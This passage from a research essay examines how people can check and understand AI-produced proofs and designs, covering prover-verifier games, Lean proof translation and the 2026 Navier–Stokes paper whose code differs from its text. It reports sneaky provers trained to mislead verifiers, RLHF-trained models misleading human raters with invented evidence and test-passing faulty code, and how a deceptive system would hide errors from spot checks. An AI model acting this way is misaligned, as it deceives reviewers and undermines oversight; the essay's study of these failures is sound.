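The errors also became harder to see. An early sneaky solution to a problem about unsold lemonade digressed into the seller's relatives and the workings of fate. A later one answered a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. They need 2.875 gallons, so they must buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution adds up the rooms and splits the bill correctly, but it calculates 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds this up to four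 gallons and charges each flatmate $100.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, collected 15,983 judgements, and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. The contractors became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people, and more of them were correct. The game therefore avoided the loss of legibility that training for correctness alone had caused.

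The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have learned or tired during that time. They caught fewer of the errors from later rounds. If that result holds, the same training also makes the writer better at misleading people.

The answer key covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches $75 through two errors that cancel out counts as correct, as does the claim that 8,051 isn't prime because it ends in 51. The verifier might still give such a solution a low score, but nothing in the training data labels it as wrong. The contractors were supposed to judge the whole solution, so their task differed slightly from the one the verifier had learned.

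### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that OpenAI's prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems after training in the prover-verifier game, compared with about 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy from training for checkability is called the legibility tax.

One likely reason for the tax is that the prover works out its answer in the same text that the verifier has to check. A mathematician who had to submit her rough notes as the finished proof would face the same problem, because dead ends and private abbreviations help her think but make the proof harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having another model write the text for the verifier.

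Kim and Lee did this by training a solver to give correct answers, then freezing it and training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The translator plays the game in place of the prover. In its faithful role it must end with the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it must argue for a wrong one. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

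They tested the method on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so translation caused almost no loss of accuracy. But that was almost guaranteed once the translator had learned to copy the answer. There is little evidence that the translations are legible. Kim and Lee ran no trials with people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

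The ordinary game also did much worse in Kim and Lee's experiments than at OpenAI, which makes the translator look better by comparison. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its low score. Their models were also small. The translator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier 1.5 billion, a much narrower gap than the thousandfold difference in compute at OpenAI.

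In their paper, a translation is "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even by a completely different argument. If the solver finds that each flatmate pays $75, the translation only has to end with $75 too. This is harmless for a theorem if the new argument is sound, but it would matter for a design whose safety depended on an assumption in the solver's working that the translation left out.

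The translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong solutions, which make up 43 per cent of its answers. If it turns a muddled wrong solution into a tidy one, the reader loses a warning sign. Kim and Lee's reward is meant to prevent this by penalising convincing translations of wrong solutions, which requires the answer key. It is unclear whether people would notice the remaining flaws in solutions to new problems.

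### Models that shorten formal proofs

Formal proofs don't need an answer key, because the kernel can check any rewritten version. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used this check to train a model to shorten Lean proofs. The problem was similar to the one at OpenAI, in that systems that learn to prove theorems are usually rewarded for any proof the kernel accepts, however long. One system's Lean proof of the first problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart.

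Few long proofs came paired with shorter ones, so Gu and colleagues had the model create its own pairs. They began with about 145,000 machine-written proofs. The model attempted four shorter versions of each, and Lean rejected invalid ones. If the shortest valid version was at least 20 per cent shorter than the original, the pair became a training example. After training on these pairs, the model repeated the process on the shortened proofs. A second method rewarded the model directly for the fraction of the proof's length it removed.

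Length is measured in tokens, the small units into which a program splits the code, excluding comments and line breaks. To shorten a proof, the trained model generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from that. After eight rounds, the average length of proofs for problems from miniF2F, a standard collection, fell from 334 tokens to 75. For harder problems from the Putnam competition, it fell from 1,468 to 811. With more computation, the model also shortened four Olympiad proofs by 44 to 54 per cent.

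Longer proofs were harder to shorten. Even halving a long proof is modest compared with the work of Sernau's team, which cut the Riemann hypothesis proof by a factor of nearly 200. The comparison is a little unfair, because ProofOptimizer's model has only 7 billion parameters and is a year older. ProofOptimizer also had no people to suggest a different argument when rewording stopped helping.

Gu and colleagues motivate their work by saying that long proofs are hard to read, but they report no tests with readers. They found that some shortened proofs took Lean much longer to check, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force search. Such a proof can also be less informative. Suppose the theorem is that no square number below 10,000 ends in 7. A very short proof tells Lean to check all 100 squares. A longer one shows that the last digit of a square depends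 only on the last digit of the original number, then checks the ten possible digits, whose squares end in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9. The longer proof explains the result and also works for squares above 10,000, but a model rewarded for shorter proofs would discard it.

The method works with any measure that a program can compute from the proof. When Gu and colleagues measured the work Lean has to do instead of the proof's length, the slow proofs disappeared and the others were only slightly longer. In principle, the measure could be how well a small model follows the proof. The kernel would still guarantee that the proof is correct, and the measure would be closer to legibility. Researchers would need to test with people whether the small model's difficulties resemble theirs.

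### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Rewriting an explanation doesn't help if the reader lacks a necessary concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people such concepts. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It never studied human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read out of its neural network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people don't have.

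When AlphaZero evaluates a chess position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, 16,384 in one of the layers that researchers studied. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights for these numbers, which gives every position a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If a position in the preferred line produced the numbers 5, 2 and 7 and its rejected counterpart produced 5, 4 and 3, a concept that uses only the third number would score the preferred position higher, by 7 to 3. The researchers searched for weights that scored the preferred position higher at every step of the line while using as few of the numbers as possible.

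This produces many candidates, most of which are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them.

The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero probably learned the concepts from these positions late in training.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. They kept the concept only if the earlier version learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

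**Novelty.** The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original set.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

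| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

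Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players are too few to show more. They also point out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general rather than taught them particular concepts. When the student was a neural network, they tested this kind of explanation by also training it on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), made the stronger claim that AlphaZero's additional knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The results support this for some of the concepts that passed the filters, but the concepts removed for failing the teachability test may include some that were too hard to teach.

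The players also learned the concepts only from examples, without anyone telling them what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues themselves find it hard to say what the bishop puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept. Teaching by example requires no new words, and a player can use an idea without being able to state it. But a reviewer usually has to give reasons for accepting a result, and other people can't examine a reason that nobody can put into words.

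### Go players after AlphaGo

Researchers have much more data on Go, although it doesn't come from an experiment. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman programs became available over the next year or so. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen.

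Move quality had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. If the first nine moves of a game have been played before but the first ten have not, the tenth counts as novel. Before the superhuman programs, novel moves scored on average about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves by comparable players at the same stage. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points.

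The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorising would help least.

- About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99 per cent of games have reached a new position by move 21.
- Players also responded better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred sequence.

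This makes pure memorisation unlikely, but it can't show how much players understood. They may have learned general principles, or just better intuitions about which kinds of position are good. The comparison over time also has no control group, so other changes in professional Go around 2016 could have contributed. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research suggested that players learn from the programs mainly in the opening.

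The Go players had advantages over the four chess grandmasters. They had years to study, could try out ideas against strong opponents, and could learn from one another. Unlimited access to a superhuman program made them better players, but not as good as the program.

### Larger gaps and no answer key

All the experiments on writing used problems the readers could have solved themselves. The contractors who judged the painting problem could have divided 1,150 by 400 given more than 45 seconds, so the time limit only imitated a gap in ability. A reviewer facing a result like the Riemann proof might not be able to judge a step even after months of study, and it is unclear whether training against a small verifier would help that reviewer.

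The game also failed when the gap in compute between the prover and the verifier was too wide or too narrow. It worked when the verifier had about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this weak may be fundamentally unable to check the work, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Nobody knows where a person would fall on this scale, or whether the same limits would apply to more capable models.

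The answer key is harder to do without, because it labels the solutions the verifier learns from and determines the prover's reward. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this. They did try rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier regardless of correctness. Even though the verifier still learned from the answer key, people judged the resulting solutions no better than before, according to the same flawed pilot study.

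Mathematics has a partial substitute in Lean's kernel, which checks formal proofs. A translator could turn a formal proof into prose, but the kernel can't check the prose. If only the conclusion were labeled, any argument for a true theorem would pass, even an invalid one. The game would therefore need labels for individual steps. One way to get them would be to translate each step back into Lean, if the translation could be trusted.

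Teaching also depends on outside checks. In the chess study, a player who picked up one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have counted as having improved. The risk is small in chess, because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games and a player with a bad idea soon starts losing. A mathematician who learns a new concept from a machine can also test it, by using it in a proof and checking the proof with a kernel. But an engineer who learns a rule for judging bridge designs from the system that produces them might have no comparable test. If the rule were wrong, the engineer would approve unsound designs with more confidence than before.

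## How a simplified account can mislead a reviewer

A simplified account of a result can leave a reviewer worse off than no account if it is wrong, because she may stop looking for the flaw. An engineer who learned a wrong rule from a machine would face the same problem. Any account short enough to read leaves something out, so a reviewer has to know which omissions are safe and how else an account can go wrong.

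### Harmless and harmful omissions

An omission makes an explanation unfaithful only if knowing the omitted fact would change the reviewer's decision. Suppose a clinic wants a battery that can run its vaccine fridge through a ten-hour power cut. The fridge draws 2 kilowatts, so it needs 20 kilowatt-hours. An AI system designs a battery installation in an unheated shed and summarizes it: "The battery stores 24 kilowatt-hours and the fridge needs 20, so the vaccines will stay cold."

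The full design also lists two losses that the summary omits. The first is a 2 per cent loss in the cable. Omitting it does no harm, because the remaining 23.5 kilowatt-hours are still enough. The second is that the battery delivers only 70 per cent of its charge below freezing. On a winter night that is 16.8 kilowatt-hours, and the fridge stops after 8.4 hours. A reviewer who knew this would reject the design, so the summary is unfaithful even though both of its numbers are correct.

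The same summary would be faithful for a clinic in Singapore, where the shed would never freeze, so nobody can judge whether an account is faithful without knowing what decision it will be used for.

Omissions also have to be weighed together. If the installation lost 2 per cent at each of ten points, a summary could safely leave out any one loss, but leaving out all ten would hide that only 19.6 kilowatt-hours reach the fridge.

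### Four failures, with or without intent

An account of the clinic's battery could fail in four ways.

- It describes a different argument. The summary credits the battery, but the design really relies on a diesel generator that starts after six hours. The fridge does stay on, but the reviewer inspects the battery and never asks who refuels the generator.
- It omits a condition that matters, such as the effect of freezing.
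- It smooths over a gap. Nobody measured how much power the fridge draws in hot weather, and the system guessed 2 kilowatts. In the summary, the guess looks like any other number. Here the design itself is incomplete, and a better summary would have shown the hole.
- It persuades without informing. "Extensive analysis confirms robust performance in all realistic conditions" makes the reviewer more confident and gives her nothing to check.

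A system that intends to deceive could use all four of these, but each can also happen without intent. A length limit can remove the line about freezing, and a careless rewrite can state a guess as fact. Empty persuasion looks the most like manipulation, but training can produce it unintentionally if the people who rate a system's accounts prefer the reassuring ones.

Whether an error is careless or deliberate hardly matters to a reviewer checking a single fridge design, because the fridge stops working either way. It matters more when she decides how to check the next design. Spot checks work reasonably well against careless errors, but a system trying to mislead her would put its errors where she was least likely to look.

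### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal model had solved the prize problem. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. OpenAI released the code together with a 166-page paper.

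The opening paragraph of the announcement doesn't mention that the result is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it, a condition that appears further down. The official problem allows a smooth force like this one, so the omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the result fits the official wording, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", apparently this one. Alpöge and Buckmaster did not announce their result for a fluid without an outside force until November.

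Experts who looked at the paper learned little from it. James Maynard found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that readers could not tell which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to the next. Buckmaster called it terribly written. He was hardly neutral, since he had been working on the same problem and was in a public dispute with OpenAI, but he was nearly as critical of the paper he had rushed out himself. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to help it review and present new results.

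Few of these readers thought the proof was wrong. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Lean code had compiled and that the community therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that any person had completely verified it. So mathematicians were trusting 166 pages they had not managed to follow, because of code that hardly anyone had compared with those pages.

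### Where the paper and the code differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) made that comparison in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They begin with a school-level example of how a check in Lean can pass while the written proof is wrong. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In their deliberately wrong proof, they factor the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and state that neither factor is ever negative. But at x = 0 the expression equals 1, while this factorisation gives −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

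A written argument contained an incorrect factorisation. When asked to write the argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only the original text and Lean's verdict would have wrongly concluded that the text was sound.

They then compared passages of OpenAI's paper with the closest theorems in its code. Lemma 8.6 in the paper is about recovering a function φ from its rate of change in a certain direction, a known function F. It uses the derivatives of F to limit the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m. This takes m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and m + 5 in the code. Controlling the second derivatives of φ, for example, takes six derivatives of F in the paper and seven in the code.

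Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies, and the difference comes from how each proof adds them up. If F has m + 4 derivatives of limited size, a wave of frequency k has a height of at most about 1/k^(m+4). Undoing the derivative can multiply that height by k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by k^m, which leaves at most about 1/k³. The waves spread in two dimensions, so roughly k of them have a frequency near k, and together they contribute at most about 1/k². The sum of these contributions over all frequencies is finite. With one derivative fewer, the contribution near each frequency k would be about 1/k, and the sum would be infinite. The code starts with one derivative more than the paper, so it has some slack.

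By this count, the paper's bound looks right. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper is correct, but they point out that the code proves a weaker bound than the one in the paper. The weaker bound suffices because F is smooth and so has as many derivatives as the proof needs.

The paper and the code also differ in an argument that two solutions must be identical. At one step, the paper bounds an effect of the pressure using a single measure of how much the two velocities differ. The bound in the code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. This extra quantity appears because the paper cites a published theorem about the operation that recovers pressure from velocity, while the code uses another inequality instead. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare, so a reader can't treat either as a version of the other.

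The team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. When they put their suspicions about each passage to GPT-6 Astra, it took about three minutes to describe the mismatch and point to the pages and lines. They had told it where to look, so it might not have found the passages on its own. Still, OpenAI had used the same model to write the Lean code, which suggests that it could have flagged at least some of the differences if someone had asked.

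The mismatches can arise without any intent to deceive. An AI system that translates a proof revises its code until Lean accepts it. The procedure doesn't compare the code's reasoning with the text's, so the system can succeed by replacing an argument as well as by preserving it. If the written proof contains a real error, the system can finish only by replacing that part.

OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy and said that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code reflects a genuine solution. OpenAI may well be right, but then Lean has checked one proof while mathematicians have spent months trying to learn from the other.

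Two mismatched passages in 166 pages don't show how much of the paper differs from the code. Bastounis and colleagues expect more mismatches, but most of the paper could still follow the code closely. Until someone compares the rest with the code, readers have to check the paper as they would any other.

### How far translations can drift

A much larger translation project seems to have gone worse. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta had reported that 56 per cent of one book's target statements were done, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly those parts of an algebraic geometry text that were already in Mathlib. Meta had tested the translations for faithfulness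 mainly by asking other AI systems.

These comments come from a few users and concern a few of the books, but they show that "verified" meant only that Lean had accepted something, and that the AI judges had missed errors that specialists noticed quickly.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. A textbook might define n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution, then make the seemingly trivial remark that (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1. If the equation has a solution for every number, n doesn't exist and the remark doesn't refer to anything. No program can decide in general whether such an n exists. If a translator writes the definition in the usual way, Lean uses 0 when n doesn't exist, as it does for 1/0, and the code still compiles.

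The theorem rules out a perfect translator, and people have no general method for these cases either. But the theorem doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, because those involve ordinary estimates that a careful translator could have kept. A translator can also stop and ask the author whether n exists, but a system rewarded for finished code has little reason to.

### Fluent writing over a gap

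Reviewers have long used the quality of a paper's writing as a rough guide to the quality of its mathematics. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Bad writing may no longer be a reliable sign of bad mathematics either, since the Navier–Stokes paper is badly written and its theorem is very probably true.

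In her slides on what she calls "vibe proving", the mathematician Emily Riehl describes an AI system that wrote a clear argument but reached a false conclusion because of a subtle error, the kind of optimistic mistake that people often make. Riehl edits a journal in a field where papers are long, technical and hard to referee. In her experience, much of the mathematical text from the best models is "pretty good and all of it looks good". A referee who skims for signs of trouble will therefore find few, even in a paper whose conclusion is wrong.

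First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, gives a rough idea of how often AI systems at the time confidently presented proofs that failed. Eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research that had never appeared online. According to The Sociable, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts reviewed them.

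OpenAI also tried the problems with a model it was still training. After consulting experts, it announced that at least five of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct, and later raised the number to six. Mathematicians then found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Consulting experts had not been enough to tell within a few days which proofs were correct.

Models have improved much since then. OpenAI quickly withdrew only three of its 722 October manuscripts, although more errors may have surfaced later or still be hidden. But a lower error rate makes each remaining error harder to catch. A referee who expects eight proofs in ten to fail will read every line with suspicion, and few people can keep that up when they expect one failure in 200.

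Authors can help by marking the weak parts of their explanations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note with his proof of the Riemann hypothesis and warned in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". A reader who sees this warning knows not to rely on the summary, although the warning doesn't make it more accurate.

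### What explanations do to people's judgement

Psychologists have known for decades that explanations persuade people. Derek Koehler concluded in a 1991 review that people who explain a claim, or just imagine it is true, become more confident in it. With AI systems, the practical question is whether explanations raise people's confidence only when the system is right.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people use an AI system's advice. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission test questions, with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the advice and the system's confidence in it, and others also saw an explanation. People did better with the AI system than alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made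 people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

An unchanged average can hide an important change in a reviewer's decisions. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 68 of the good ones and rejects 10 of the bad ones, so she makes 78 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the good ones but rejects only 2 of the bad ones. She still makes 78 correct decisions, but she now accepts 18 bad recommendations instead of 10. If wrongly rejecting a design delays a project by a week and wrongly accepting one causes a bridge to collapse, the explanations have done serious harm.

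Newer experiments with chatbots have produced similar results. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Also in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the added length did not improve accuracy.

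Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when the explanation was internally inconsistent. They sensibly took the inconsistency as a sign of trouble. A person or machine that tidies an explanation before the reviewer sees it may therefore remove one of the few clues she would have used.

Training can make the problem worse. AI companies commonly train models on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave participants between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After feedback training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programs. Without being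 told to deceive anyone, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

Those figures may be unreliable. A later review of the study's code, posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that bugs in the training set-up had made misleading answers much more likely, and it did not find the effect after correcting one of the experiments. Rewarding approval still creates the incentive, because a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one. How strongly this affects models in ordinary training is still uncertain.

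Almost all of these participants were members of the public or hired workers with a few minutes per item. A specialist who spends a month on a proof should be harder to fool, but the errors she faces are also much more difficult to spot. No comparable experiments have tested experts judging results beyond their own ability.

### The feeling of having understood

A reviewer may not notice when she hasn't understood an account, because people are bad at judging their own understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out step by step how some of these worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped, because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The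 illusion was weaker for knowledge such as the plots of films, perhaps because people have more practice at retelling them.

People can feel that they understand something because others understand it. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb reported in 2016 that participants claimed to understand an invented natural phenomenon better if they read that scientists had explained it, even though the text didn't include the explanation. Similarly, someone reading the paper that accompanies a formal proof might feel surer than she should that she understands the argument, because she knows that the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

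The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied this research to science in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They warned that researchers who rely on AI tools may think they understand a subject better than they do, may mistake the questions the tools can handle for all the questions worth asking, and may treat the tools as free of any point of view. Scientists could then produce more while understanding less. Messeri and Crockett argued from earlier findings in psychology and the study of science, and didn't measure how common these illusions are among working scientists.

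The Navier–Stokes paper gave its readers no illusion of understanding, because they knew they were lost and told reporters so. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could help his field after "some serious re-writing", and he is probably right. But if an AI system rewrites the paper to be pleasant to read, a mathematician could come away satisfied with an argument that differs from both the original text and the Lean code.

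### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations do sometimes expose errors. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model added up a contribution from each factor or pair of factors, so doctors could inspect each contribution separately. A history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, but doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model probably learned this pattern because hospitals treated asthma patients faster and more aggressively, so more of them survived.

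The model had scored well on test data, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the problem. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first could have sent home patients who were in danger. Once the doctors saw the contribution, they could set it to zero.

The reviewers had two advantages here. The explanation was the model itself, so it could not describe a different calculation from the one that produced the predictions. The doctors also already knew something about asthma that they could check the explanation against. A reader of the Navier–Stokes paper has neither advantage where the paper differs from the code.

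In five experiments with 731 participants, published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied when people make the effort to use an explanation. Participants had to find their way out of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, explanations that were easy to check made people less likely to follow bad suggestions, but the benefit shrank when the explanations took more work to check. People also relied less on bad suggestions when more money was at stake. The finding about checking effort fits Bansal's results, because a few highlighted words in a review don't make it much quicker to judge whether the advice is right.

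A route drawn on a maze is a good explanation because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The factors 83 and 97 are just as easy to check. But checking whether a summary of a long proof is faithful can take as much work as reading the proof. Hansen's team needed two weeks to find the mismatches in a paper, even though everything they needed for the comparison had been published.

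## How an explanation can be tested

Comparing an explanation with a long proof line by line is slow, as Hansen's team found. It is often quicker to work out what else would have to be true if the explanation were right, and check that. For example, suppose the explanation is that 8,051 isn't prime because it ends in 51. Then 151 couldn't be prime either, but it is.

### Predicting new cases

A system is simulatable if a person can predict what it will do in cases she hasn't seen, and a good explanation should make those predictions more accurate. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people read an explanation and predict the system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and work out what would have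 to change to get a different output. Later researchers have usually changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output.

The summary of the clinic's battery is a simple example. A reader is asked whether the fridge will keep running through an 11-hour power cut in summer. She works out that it needs 22 of the battery's 24 kilowatt-hours and correctly predicts that it will. She predicts the same for a ten-hour cut on a freezing night, but a simulation of the full design shows the fridge stopping early. Her mistake shows that the summary left out the effect of cold, which questions about summer alone would not have revealed.

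In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed experiments to isolate how much explanations help. They recruited 32 students to predict the decisions of two neural networks. One network judged whether extracts from film reviews were positive, and the other used personal records to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 of a network's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and made the predictions again. The networks were wrong on half the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answers.

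Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation. LIME, a widely used method, runs the network on many slightly altered copies of an input and lists the features that mattered most. It improved students' predictions about income by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 per cent. Another method, which showed the most similar case the network had stored, improved counterfactual predictions by nearly 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. These two results are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the significance test by chance.

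In one failure, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and LIME gave a tiny weight to every word it listed. When Hase and Bansal changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the classification switched to negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted this switch, since nothing in the weights indicated that those words mattered.

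The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the network's decisions better when they had rated the explanation highly. A reviewer who says an explanation made sense to her has therefore not shown that she can use it to predict what a system will decide.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues extend the test to language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model says that a monkey would not outlive a person, because people live to about 80 on average. A reader can infer that the model will also say that the average person reaches 70. If it doesn't, the explanation fails the test. A question about tortoises doesn't count, because the explanation implies nothing about them. They found that readers' inferences were often wrong and that plausible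 explanations did no better than implausible ones.

Testing explanations on people is slow, so researchers often use a second model as the reader. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), this reader has the same architecture as the model whose answers it predicts. This makes it a doubtful stand-in for a person, because similar models may learn similar patterns whatever the explanation contains. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, for example by answering the question itself and predicting that the other model will give the same answer.

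As a partial remedy, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict each answer with and without the explanation. If the reader gets 85 out of 100 right without the explanation and 86 with it, the explanation has added very little, although 86 per cent would look impressive on its own.

Nearly all of this research is about predicting what an AI system will do. A reviewer could test an explanation of a theorem or a design in the same way, but only if she can find out the right answers, such as by running a simulation she trusts.

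### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe a way to test explanations without asking people to judge them. They used an explanation of how a small neural network works to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of its inputs right. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

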